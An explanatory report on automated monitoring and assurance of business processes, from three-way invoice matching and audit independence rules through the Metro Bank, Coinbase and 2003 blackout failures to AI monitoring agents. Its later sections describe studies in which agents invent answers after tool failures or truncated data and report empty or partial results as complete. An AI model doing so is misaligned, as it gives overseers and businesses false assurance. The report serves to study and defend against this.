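# Relying on AI Agents to Monitor and Assure Business Processes

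## What automated monitoring and assurance are

Automated monitoring is the use of software, called a monitor, to check a business process continuously or at short intervals and report problems. Companies use monitors to check payments, payroll, access rights, system security and factory operations. Many monitors are a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Others, called monitoring agents, run on an AI model that chooses its own steps, such as which records to fetch and whether to escalate what it finds.

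Suppose a manufacturer orders 100 pumps at $200 each. The warehouse records a delivery of 90, but the supplier invoices for 100 and the accounts department pays. Each record looks normal by itself, and the $2,000 overpayment is visible only when someone compares the order, delivery record and invoice. Accountants call this comparison a three-way match, and it is well suited to automated monitoring. Every night, the software matches the day's invoices to their orders and delivery records and lists any invoice whose quantities or prices disagree with them.

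An exception is a single record that breaks a fixed rule, like the pump invoice. An anomaly is a pattern that departs from a statistical model's predictions, and it may be harmless. If a supplier's invoices triple in March, that is an anomaly, but the factory may have won a large contract. An exception or anomaly becomes an alert when the monitor sends it to a person or another system for action.

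Assurance is a conclusion, backed by evidence, that a process or control works as it should, given to someone who will rely on it. A control is any step managers take to keep a risk down, such as a rule against paying for goods that never arrived. A finance director gives assurance, for example, by telling the board that payment controls worked this quarter. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, defines assurance in *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025) as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence when they compare an activity with established criteria. The definition covers the speaker's intent, but whether the confidence is deserved depends on the evidence. A list of alerts is not enough, and a monitor's failure to find problems is weak evidence until someone knows which problems it would have detected.

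Oversight is the work people do to check, correct, override or stop a monitor. Reliance is acting on a monitor's reports, or on the absence of alerts, without checking for oneself. A clerk who releases the evening's payments because no alert arrived is relying on the monitor, probably without thinking of this as a decision.

### Monitoring and auditing

The same nightly match can be called continuous monitoring or continuous auditing, depending on who uses it. The IIA sorts an organisation into three lines. Operational managers, here in the purchasing and accounts departments, are the first line, and they own the risks and run the controls. Compliance and risk departments are the second line and challenge those managers. Internal audit is the third and gives the board an independent view of the other two. In continuous monitoring, the first two lines use automated tests to pick out transactions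 that break the expected pattern. Continuous auditing is internal audit's own ongoing assessment of risks and controls. Internal audit also tests management's monitoring, and the IIA calls the combination of this testing and continuous auditing "continuous assurance".

According to the guide, the techniques for monitoring and assurance overlap heavily. The two differ in who is responsible for the result and how they use it. The accounts department runs the match to stop bad payments, while internal audit runs it to judge whether the department is stopping them.

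"Continuous" tests don't have to run constantly. The IIA suggests testing for duplicate invoices daily, payroll each pay period, and company purchase cards monthly, because the card statements arrive monthly. The tests also cover the settings of automated controls. Auditors record the baseline settings and watch for changes, since controls in computer systems often weaken before errors show up in the data. In the pump example, suppose someone widens the permitted mismatch between invoice and delivery from 2% to 15%. The match still runs every night, but a delivery ten pumps short now passes. The exception count falls, so the process seems to have improved to anyone who looks only at that count.

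The IIA says internal auditors should test more where management monitors little, and may scale back duplicate tests where management monitors a process from end to end. Before relying on that monitoring, it "may be beneficial" for auditors to find out whether it is reliable by reviewing what it detected, how managers responded, and the security and change control around the monitor itself. That wording is mild, given that fewer tests are justified only if the monitoring is reliable. If auditors cut their own tests and skip this review, the board will believe the company has two checks when it has only one.

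Auditors who run the monitor themselves risk their independence. Internal auditors often build a test and then hand it to management, and the IIA warns them not to end up owning it, because ownership may impair their independence and objectivity. The rule is stricter for outside accountants. The *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) distinguishes between separate and ongoing evaluations of a client's controls. Separate evaluations happen periodically, stand apart from the business process, and generally leave independence intact. Ongoing evaluations are routine operations performed inside the process in real time. An accountant who performs them has taken over part of the client's internal control, and under the code, no safeguard can then preserve independence.

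In the pump example, an outside auditor who samples 200 payments each quarter and redoes the match is checking someone else's control. If the auditor's software clears every invoice before payment, the auditor is operating the control and must give an opinion on their own work at year end. The AICPA also rules out an arrangement in which managers base their own claims about internal control primarily on the accountant's work.

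Under the code, accountants should weigh how often they test together with how significant the controls are and how much of the business they cover. Auditors may still test as extensively as they like for their own audit. The most important factor is whether the client's process has come to depend on the result. Automation makes it easy to create that dependence unintentionally, because once a quarterly test has been scripted, running it every night takes almost no extra effort, and a client who receives the output every morning will soon start to use it.

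### From embedded code to AI agents

Automated monitoring predates the current interest in AI. Groomer and Murthy (2018) proposed the embedded audit module in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, which first appeared in 1989. The module is a section of code inside an application program that captures information of interest to auditors as the program runs. They demonstrated it on INGRESS, an early relational database, and added an interface that let auditors query the collected information.

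AT&T Bell Laboratories took a different approach at about the same time. The company's internal auditors needed a way to audit large real-time systems that left no paper records. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) described a system for auditing large databases, and *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, republished as Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018) gave a fuller account. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives an insider's account of the work. Code planted in a live system can slow it down, so the team began by copying the reports that the system already produced, sending them to a separate workstation, and extracting the figures there.

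The workstation compared those figures, which the team called metrics, with standards and with each other. For a billing system the metrics included the number of bills due to go out, the number that a severe data error had held back, and the total dollars billed. An "analytic" then stated how such figures ought to relate. In Vasarhelyi's billing example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices it was holding back. When the two sides differed by more than a threshold, an alarm appeared. The team found that it wanted four levels of alarm:

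- minor faults in the auditing system itself
- operational problems for the managers of the process
- problems serious enough to call in an auditor
- crises that top management should hear about at once

Setting the thresholds was a weak point from the start. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set them, and would acquire both only by running such a system. The team tested its prototype on two very large financial systems. Starting up cost more than a traditional audit because someone had to describe each system and write down what its auditors knew, but tests that auditors used to perform once a year then ran daily.

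Vasarhelyi also distinguished monitoring from ordinary auditing. Monitoring requires constant measurement, standards for how the process should behave, and a chance for managers to step in soon after something goes wrong, which an audit months later cannot offer. By 1996, he expected that an audit could eventually rest purely on exception reports, with the auditor stepping in only when one arrived and otherwise relying on the absence of reports.

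In 1999 a joint study by the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants and the AICPA formally defined the continuous audit as a method by which independent auditors provide written assurance on something for which management is responsible, in a series of reports issued at nearly the same time as the underlying events or shortly afterwards. This definition requires more than the Bell Laboratories system produced. The system's on-screen alarms showed auditors where to look, but a continuous audit requires auditors to commit to a conclusion in writing.

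In 2004, Vasarhelyi, Alles and Kogan addressed how much of an audit software could take over by dividing continuous auditing into four levels. The first verifies individual transactions, such as whether the pumps a company ordered arrived and whether the right amount went to the right account. The second checks measurement rules, such as whether the company should book the pumps as an expense or as equipment it will use for years. The third checks estimates, such as the sum the company sets aside for goods it has received but has no invoice for yet. The fourth checks high-level judgements, such as whether a key supplier will stay in business long enough to honour its warranties. Fixed scripts handle the first level well and parts of the second. They are less suited to the higher levels, where the evidence is in contracts, emails and memos, and the right question changes from case to case.

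In a December 2024 post on building agents, the AI developer Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which language models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), similarly describes an agentic system as one that can pursue a goal across several steps without step-by-step human instruction. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls this guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator in the world.

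A script that checks the pump invoice reports that the invoice lists 100 pumps and the delivery 90. A monitoring agent may go on to search the correspondence, find an email in which the supplier promises the last ten pumps for next week, and check the delivery log again. It then writes that the discrepancy is a timing difference and not a loss. If the company has connected the agent to the payment system, the agent may also hold the payment or let it through.

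Each of those abilities can fail in its own way. The supplier's email may be false, or the agent may stop searching too early. The FRC warns that a model which combines the work of other components may invent conclusions and attribute them to those components. An agent whose query failed can therefore still produce a fluent paragraph stating that every invoice matched, whereas a script that crashes usually leaves an empty file or an error message.

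Many real designs fall between a script and an autonomous agent. In a hypothetical case from the FRC, an audit firm's tool reads a client's sales contracts to find those most likely to hide revenue errors. The designers fixed the sequence in advance. A language model extracts and evaluates the relevant clauses, ordinary code turns the evaluations into a risk score, and contracts above a threshold go to the auditor. The model's main freedom is deciding when an evaluation is uncertain enough to refer to a human. Human oversight also depends on the design. A person using a simple chatbot prompts each action and can review each answer, while people using an agent may set the goal and then see the work only at certain control points. Whoever chooses those points therefore determines how much of the work people see.

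### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silence

A monitor may or may not raise an alert on a record, and the record may or may not have a real problem, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the manufacturer makes 10,000 payments in a month, 50 of them wrong, and the monitor raises 200 alerts.

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 hits | 160 false alarms |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,790 correct silences |

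The base rate, meaning the share of all records that contain a real problem, is 0.5%. Precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 20%. The monitor catches 40 of the 50 bad payments, but four in five of its alerts are false alarms that take time to check. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when problems are this rare. This monitor classifies 98.3% of payments correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% correctly.

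Clerks who investigate the 200 alerts will find out, more or less, which were hits and which were false alarms. Nobody investigates the 9,800 payments that raised no alert, so the company can't tell the ten misses from the rest. It can therefore know its monitor's precision quite well while having no idea of its miss rate.

With a monitoring agent, a miss can also occur after the agent has noticed the problem. The agent may notice the ten missing pumps, accept the supplier's false email and close the matter without telling anyone. The payment still ends up in the bottom row, because only what the agent flags counts for someone who relies on it.

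### From records to report

Several steps link a bad payment to what a board believes about payment controls. The order, delivery and invoice records must first reach the monitor. A rule, a statistical model or an agent then detects the mismatch, and an alert must reach someone who can act on it. That person might call the warehouse or close the alert unread. Someone also periodically tests the monitor against known errors to learn what it misses. Correction covers the $2,000 payment, the faulty rule, and any earlier payments that the same fault let through. Finally, the finance director tells the board that payment controls are working. A failure at an early step may not show in that report. If one plant's invoices stop reaching the monitor, it has nothing to compare for that plant and raises no alerts there, so the report shows no problem.

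## Getting complete data to the monitor and knowing it is running

A morning without alerts may mean that every invoice was in order, that no invoices reached the nightly match, or that the software never started. The clerk can tell these cases apart only if the monitor reports how many records it checked and when. A report of "no exceptions among 1,000 invoices, checked at 2 a.m." is evidence about the payments, provided those 1,000 were all the invoices there were to check.

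### How records reach the monitor

Like the Bell Laboratories system, most monitors work on copies of the data. A program extracts new records from the source system, often selecting them by time stamp, and writes them to a file. A loading program then reads the file and checks each record. It may reject an invoice because the supplier number is blank, or because the matching order is missing and the monitor would have nothing to compare the invoice with. The
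second check enforces referential integrity, the rule that a record's linked records must already be present. Records that pass enter the monitor's own database, where the detection rules run.

A small fault in one record can keep many others from reaching the monitor. If the loader rejects a supplier's record because it has no postcode, it also rejects every order that refers to that supplier and every invoice that refers to those orders. Records can also be missed because of their dates. If the extraction program selects yesterday's deliveries by delivery date, it skips a delivery that the warehouse enters two days late. Some monitors also refuse records from earlier days, so they never check a record that missed its nightly run.

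### Metro Bank

In November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, fined Metro Bank £16.7 million over a money-laundering monitor that had failed to check about 6% of the bank's transactions. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the failure.

The monitor went live on 6 June 2016. It took customer, account and transaction records in files from a data store that held a near-real-time view of the bank's core system. It accepted an account record only if it already had the customer's record, and a transaction record only if it already had the account's.

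The fault affected customers who opened an account and used it on the same day, which is ordinary behavior. Their account records were stamped one day after the processing day, but the extraction code selected records stamped one day before it, so it left these records out of the file. The transactions went through correctly, but the monitor rejected them because it had no record of the account. It kept rejecting that customer's transactions until the account record next changed.

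This fault alone kept at least 46.7 million transactions, worth £31.6 billion, from reaching the monitor. Including other rejected records, the monitor had missed at least 60.5 million transactions worth more than £51 billion by December 2020, out of just over a billion transactions in total.

From the start, the monitor put rejected records in folders that staff called "Bad Data", along with a file giving the reasons. But the bank had a process only for rejected customer records, and the team that ran it could correct only about a third of them because it had no access to the rest. Nobody regularly reviewed the rejected accounts and transactions. The folders also received thousands of internal bookkeeping entries a day, which never needed monitoring but had been left in the feed by mistake, so staff who looked there couldn't tell how many of the rejected transactions were customers' own.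 Metro later couldn't establish who had been responsible for the completeness of the data before January 2020.

Junior staff tried to raise the problem. In January 2018 a senior committee agreed to review it, then removed the action from its minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". That April, staff reported that 0.48% of customers were missing from the monitor, but that it had rejected 10.8% of March's transactions, a figure that included the internal entries. They also said that nobody compared the source's records with the monitor's, so "if a record fails to extract, it may fail silently". Account records had been failing silently for 22 months. A risk board ranked the problem among its top five, handed it to a junior colleague who was moving to another team, and stopped tracking it. The proof the senior committee had asked for required a proper count, which the bank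 did not have.

Metro found the fault in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its core system. It applied a fix on 21 July, and rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 that month to 438 in August. The bank did not learn how well the fix had worked until after December 2020.

Checking the transactions the monitor had already missed was harder, because it could not load transactions from earlier dates. For this review, called the look-back, Metro compared the full list of accounts in the data store with those in the monitor and found about 238,000 missing. It then reran the monitor's tests on those customers' accounts, which produced 10,162 alerts. An audit found that a coding error had left some customers out of the look-back, and a second pass added 4,946 alerts. The work ended in March 2022, almost six years after launch, and led to 153 reports of suspicious activity and 43 notices closing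 customers' accounts. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same group, so the gap had not hidden most of the suspicious activity it eventually reported, but it did delay the remaining reports, some by years.

### Counting what was sent and what arrived

On 17 December 2020 the data store began sending a daily "count file" with each batch, giving the number of customer, account and transaction records in it. Metro could then compare what the data store had sent with what the monitor had accepted or rejected, and a mismatch triggered an email to the financial crime team. Comparing what a source system sent with what the monitor received is called reconciliation, and it rests on a simple identity:

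sent = accepted + rejected

Suppose the pump manufacturer has three plants, which together record 1,000 invoices in a day.

| Plant | In the ledger | Sent | Accepted | Rejected | Sent but unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 400 | 397 | 3 | 0 |
| South | 350 | 350 | 310 | 2 | 38 |
| West | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity fails at South, where 38 invoices disappeared between the file and the monitor, perhaps because the loading program stopped early. None of West's 250 invoices left the ledger, but West still balances because all three of its counts are zero. To catch that, the company has to compare the number of invoices in the ledger with the number sent, allowing for any records it leaves out on purpose. North balances too, but someone still has to correct its three rejected invoices.

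Metro's original fault resembled West's. The missing account records were never sent, so they would not have appeared on either side of the identity. Those accounts' transactions were sent and rejected, so they would have balanced, and the warning sign would have been the number of rejections. The FCA believes an effective reconciliation from June 2016 could have exposed the error sooner. That is plausible if the bank had also set a limit on rejections or compared full lists of accounts, as it eventually did in the look-back. Record counts also miss errors that cancel out, such as one lost invoice and one duplicate. Comparing the total value of the invoices on each side catches most such errors.

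Even a complete feed doesn't guarantee that every rule checks every record. In November 2025, Ireland's central bank fined the crypto company Coinbase Europe €21.5 million. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025), faulty configuration left more than 30 million transactions improperly monitored over 12 months, about 31% of the company's total for the period. Coinbase blamed three coding errors that kept five of its 21 detection scenarios from screening every transaction, according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). Because the other 16 scenarios still worked, alerts didn't suddenly stop and reveal the fault. Counting the records each scenario screened would have shown the gap. Coinbase took almost three years to finish screening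 the affected transactions, which led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions.

Some regulators now require complete data. A New York regulation, in the text published by Justia, requires financial institutions to identify every relevant data source and ensure that its data is transferred completely and accurately.

### When the monitor itself stops

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed while its data feed kept working. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system still collected mostly valid readings from the grid, but the operators relied on alarms to know which readings mattered, and the company had not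 set up an alarm to alert them if the alarm software failed.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages went to the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. But the alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether they worked. Meanwhile, the pens on some of the paper charts were drawing flat lines at the last values they had received.

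At 14:32, a neighbouring utility had phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees. An operator told the IT staff about the alarm problem at 15:42. Just after 16:00 the failures began to cascade across the grid, and 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began*, from its interim report, blamed the untrimmed trees and poor support from the regional grid coordinators as well as the silent alarms. It also listed two failures that apply to any monitor: FirstEnergy had no procedures for keeping operators informed of whether their tools were working, or for testing those tools effectively after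 a repair.

One of those coordinators, MISO, had a simpler failure the same day. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran MISO's model of the grid every five minutes, fixed a problem, ran the model successfully by hand and went to lunch. He forgot to switch the trigger back on, and his colleagues didn't notice until about 14:40.

The usual way to check that a monitor is running is a heartbeat, a short signal that it sends at fixed intervals. A separate program raises an alarm when the signal stops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, now has a similar requirement in *TOP-010-1(i)*, under which grid operators must have a tool that notifies them when their alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat monitors as an example. It adds that the tool must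 not fail at the same time as the alarm processor, so a heartbeat monitor on the same server as the alarm processor would break the rule.

But a heartbeat may show only that a program is running. FirstEnergy's restarted server would have passed that test at 15:08. A stronger check sends a test alert along the whole route that a real one would take. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a training page for the open-source monitoring software Prometheus, describes how engineers write a rule that is always true, so that it always produces an alert, and send that alert to an outside service every few minutes. If the alert stops arriving, the service contacts the staff. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends testing the full route over setting separate alarms on each component. The software company Grafana Labs combines the two approaches. Its *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor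 all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes servers in several locations that watch each other and all the company's other monitoring servers, with a similar outside check on their own alerts.

An always-true rule needs no business data, so its test alert would keep arriving even if West's invoices stopped. The company also needs an alarm on missing data. For batch jobs, Prometheus suggests an alarm when the job hasn't succeeded for some set time, which should be long enough for at least two full runs. For a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, that means about ten hours. By the same arithmetic, the limit for a nightly match that takes an hour would be 50 hours, which is too long if payments leave every morning. In that case, Prometheus advises running the job more often, so that a single failure does no harm. A match that opens an empty file and finishes without an error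 should not count as a success, unless the plant was closed that day.

### What AI agents add

A monitoring agent needs all of these checks. It also chooses its own queries, so the records it examines may change from run to run. The experiments below tested general-purpose agents on other tasks, but a monitoring agent would encounter the same faults.

Expired permissions are among the easier faults to notice. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents, none of them among the strongest available, in 2,100 runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs and made up an answer in 15.3%. When the data was truncated or otherwise degraded, they made up answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported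 their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. The agents rarely repeated a query that had returned damaged data, because they had no sign that it had failed. For the same reason, a permission that has narrowed is more dangerous than one that has expired. An agent that loses access to one plant's invoices may get a shorter list and no error.

Ordinary software interfaces often shorten lists in this way. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested the interfaces of public research databases. When they asked for more records per page than the interface allowed, six of the 14 they could test returned fewer than requested without reporting an error. Ten of 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database. An agent that misnames a filter when asking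 for the number of unpaid invoices over $10,000 could therefore receive a count of all invoices.

An agent, like a clerk, can't tell from an empty result alone whether nothing exists or the search was wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for people with the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. When they searched for "vice_president", they got no results and no error. In tests of twelve models, 94 runs ended with this kind of empty result. The models told the user that nothing existed in 41% of those runs, and in 12% they tried another search term but never found the right one. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform carried the queries, though their remedy is simple and doesn't depend on that platform. When they listed the permitted values in the interface's machine-readable description, failures on the worst field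 fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

Interfaces also change after a company has tested its agent. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared versions of the connectors that link agents to other software. One version of DBHub, a database connector, let a request alter the database in a supposedly read-only mode, while a later version blocked the same request. Some such changes leave the connector's published description the same, so comparing descriptions doesn't reveal them. The model can change as well. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of an upgrade that slightly alters a model's output format and crashes the program that reads it. Scheduled readiness checks, in which the agent answers questions with known answers, can catch some of the changes that are less visible than a crash.

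Stale documents are harder to detect because they are complete and readable. An agent may check invoices against last year's price list and find that they all match. NERC lists measurements "not updated within a predetermined time period" among the faults that grid operators may need to look for, and the same test works for an agent's documents. The software around the agent can record the date of each document and reject any older than the company allows. A five-year-old contract may still be in force, however, so the company also needs to record which version of each document is current.

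For counts, Dip and colleagues found a check much like reconciliation, in which paid invoices plus unpaid invoices should equal all invoices. If the database ignores the paid or unpaid filter, both queries return all 1,000 invoices, and the total of 2,000 reveals the fault. Seven openly available models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulty runs without the check and in 70.1% when the check only warned them. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%. On three stronger GPT-5.6 models, the full system cut the rate from 70.2% to 0.5%. The agents mostly avoided error by saying that they could not determine the count. That answer is useful from a monitor as long as it reaches someone as an alert and the records are marked as unchecked.

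## How rules, statistical models and AI agents detect problems

Once an invoice reaches the monitor, the pump manufacturer could check it for problems using a rule that compares it with the delivery record, a statistical model that predicts how much the company should pay that day, or an AI agent that reads the paperwork. These methods use different evidence and miss different problems, so a company will often want more than one.

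### Rules

A rule takes particular fields from one or more records, tests a condition that is either true or false, and reports an exception when the condition fails. For the pump invoice, the condition might be:

|quantity invoiced − quantity delivered| ÷ quantity delivered ≤ 2%

With 100 pumps invoiced and 90 delivered, the left side is 11.1%, so the software lists the invoice as an exception, along with the rule it broke and the two quantities. Other common rules check that no two invoices have the same supplier, number and amount, or that the person who approved an order didn't also place it. The software applies every rule to every record, gives the same result each time it checks the same data, and can show exactly how it reached that result.

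Missing values need their own rule. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a number with an empty field gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a query for mismatches leaves those rows out. A carelessly written check could therefore miss an invoice with no recorded delivery quantity, which deserves more suspicion than one that is off by ten pumps.

Even well-written rules catch only the errors they cover. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) made 1,942 copies of the published accounts of 43 large American companies and planted one error in each. A program checked 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms on the original accounts but caught only 52.8% of the errors. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, because it had rules for those links, but only 14.2% of the errors in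 comparisons between years. At the tightest tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference. The program caught errors of 0.5% in figures that a rule covered but missed errors of 20% in figures that no rule covered.

When Panda doubled the number of rules from 15 to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts, because some of the new rules held only roughly. One equated a company's investment cash flow with its spending on buildings and equipment, which is wrong for any company that also bought another business. The original 15 rules raised no false alarms because Panda had chosen relationships that held exactly in the clean data, but a company writing rules for its own payments rarely has such clean data.

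Rules can be much noisier on real ledgers. A ledger consists of journal entries, each recording a transaction as matching debits and credits. Auditors run standard tests on these entries to find patterns that have indicated problems before. According to *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026), these tests often produce very large lists that take a lot of work to check. *AuditCopilot* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Both projects tried to improve on the rules with machine learning.

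Rules also depend on the records being true. If a warehouse clerk colluding with the supplier falsely records a delivery of 100 pumps, the order, delivery record and invoice still agree. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about published accounts. The figures in fraudulent accounts may be consistent with each other, and managers may attribute growth to strong customer demand when it came from recording sales too early.

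### Statistical models and continuity equations

A statistical model can notice that something is unusual without a rule for it. It takes in past figures, calculates the value to expect now and a range around it, and flags an anomaly when the actual value falls outside the range. The simplest version compares today's payments with the average for past days. A better one uses the fact that purchasing is a chain, in which goods arrive some days after the company orders them and payments follow some days after that. For the pump manufacturer, the link between deliveries and payments might be:

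P(t) = a + b × G(t − 3) + e(t)

Here P(t) is the value of the invoices the company pays on day t, G(t − 3) is the value of the goods it received three working days earlier, and e(t) is the error, the part of the payments that the equation does not predict. Regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors over past days. Auditing researchers call this kind of equation a continuity equation, after the equations in physics that describe how a fluid flows.

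Suppose a is $5,000 and b is 0.9. If goods worth $100,000 arrive on Monday, the model predicts payments of $95,000 on Thursday. If past errors had a standard deviation of $10,000, the company might accept anything within two standard deviations, from $75,000 to $115,000. Payments of $130,000 would be an anomaly. The company may have paid some invoices twice, or paid early to get a discount. The model shows only that the total is $35,000 higher than expected, so someone still has to find the invoices responsible. It would miss the $2,000 pump overpayment, which is much smaller than the $20,000 margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary days will also fall outside two standard deviations and raise false alarms, or roughly one working day a month for each equation.

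Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu (2014) tested this approach in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*. They used nine months of real records of supply orders, deliveries and payments from ten facilities of a large healthcare provider. Their system first applied rules and set aside the records that broke them as exceptions, then applied continuity equations to the rest. The order matters because a model's accepted range depends on the data used to fit it. One mistyped order for 10,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100 could widen the range for months.

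The researchers tried several kinds of equation, from plain regression to models in which each step depends on earlier values of all the others. A model with less accurate predictions needs a wider accepted range, so it reliably catches only larger errors.

They then planted errors in the data to see which ones the models would flag. Models of daily data caught errors that models of weekly totals missed. To see how this can happen, suppose a model predicts a company's daily payments, its prediction errors have a standard deviation of $40,000, and someone pays a false invoice for $50,000. The invoice is 1.25 standard deviations in the daily data. Over a five-day week, independent daily prediction errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only by the square root of five, to about $89,000. The invoice is still $50,000, so it is only 0.56 standard deviations in the weekly total.

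The researchers also simulated an auditor who investigates each anomaly the same day and corrects the figure before the model makes its next prediction. This improved detection in most conditions. The models predict from recent figures, so an uncorrected error can distort the next few days' predictions and hide a second error. The benefit depends on prompt investigation. If a company runs the model every day but investigates only at the end of the month, the model will predict from uncorrected data for weeks. Real investigators will also sometimes change a correct figure by mistake.

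Other statistical models score individual records, so that auditors can start with the most unusual ones. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, compared nine such detectors on the ledgers of four real companies, in which they had planted five types of anomaly. On the largest ledger, which had about 280,000 entries, three of the detectors each put about 98 anomalies in their top 100. But at least 95.8 of these, on average, were of one type, entries posted to an account that the company had never used before.

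This happened because these three detectors learn the usual structure of the entries, try to rebuild each entry from it, and give a high score to any entry they rebuild badly. Each account had its own column in the data, so an entry in a never-used account stood out far more than one with an odd amount. A fourth detector, which scores entries by their distance from the most similar ones, found only about a third as many anomalies in its top 100, but these were of several types. An auditor with time to check only 100 entries would therefore learn about more kinds of problem from the fourth detector, despite its lower hit rate.

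Some anomalies show up only when an auditor compares several entries, as with the pump invoice and its delivery record. On a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, these anomalies almost never ranked in the top 1,000 for any of the nine detectors. The detectors score one row at a time, so better scoring alone may not help. Feeding the auditor's verdicts back into another detector raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The verdicts all came from entries that the detector had already ranked highly, so it mostly learned to find more anomalies of the types it was already finding.

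### How an agent investigates an invoice

An alert or a schedule starts a monitoring agent, which has tools such as database queries and document search, and usually a written procedure. The agent works in a loop: the model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that the model can choose the wrong subgoal, fail to detect that a result is incomplete, or stop for the wrong reason.

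An agent's procedure can be strict. *ESCROW* (2026) includes a template for agents that audit documents. For each check, the template gives the rule to enforce, the tools to use, how to record the result and when to skip the check. If an agent can't find the documents, it must stop and report this before it runs any checks.

Suppose the nightly match flags the pump invoice on Tuesday, and payment is due on Friday. The agent fetches the order, delivery record and invoice and confirms that the supplier has billed for ten more pumps than the delivery record shows. The ten pumps may have arrived without anyone recording them, they may still be on their way, or the supplier may have overcharged, by mistake or on purpose.

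The agent searches the delivery log for a second delivery and finds none. Before it treats the empty result as evidence, it has to confirm that the search covered the right warehouse and dates, that it had permission to see the records, and that the query finished. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an agent that investigates faults in Meta's computer systems.

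The agent then finds an email in which the supplier promises to send the last ten pumps next week. This is only the supplier's word, so the agent looks for a shipment in the carrier's tracking system and finds nothing. It also checks the supplier's invoices from the past year and finds three others that charged the full amount for incomplete deliveries. In two of these cases, the missing goods never arrived.

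The agent writes that the invoice is $2,000 too high, that it found no evidence of a second shipment, and that the supplier has overcharged before. It links each statement to the record that supports it and notes that it had no access to one overflow warehouse. It recommends paying for 90 pumps and referring the supplier to the purchasing manager. It does not say whether the supplier overcharged on purpose, because there is not enough evidence to tell.

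An orderly investigation can still reach the wrong conclusion. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a test of AI models on accounting tasks. The model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a fictional law firm recorded costs it had paid on behalf of clients. The firm should have recorded some of these as an asset to recover later. The model opened the right workbooks, made 41 tool calls, and found that the account and its supporting ledger both had zero balances. It reported that the two reconciled and that the balance needed no adjustment, pending a review of some records kept elsewhere.

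But the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, and the model had retrieved the bills without opening the contract addendum with the instructions for treating them. The zeros matched because the fees were missing from both the account and the ledger, as with the plant whose invoices never left the ledger.

### How accurate agents are

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already old by then. Both were good at detecting when financial statements disagreed with the underlying transactions, but GPT-4 identified the type of error only about half the time.

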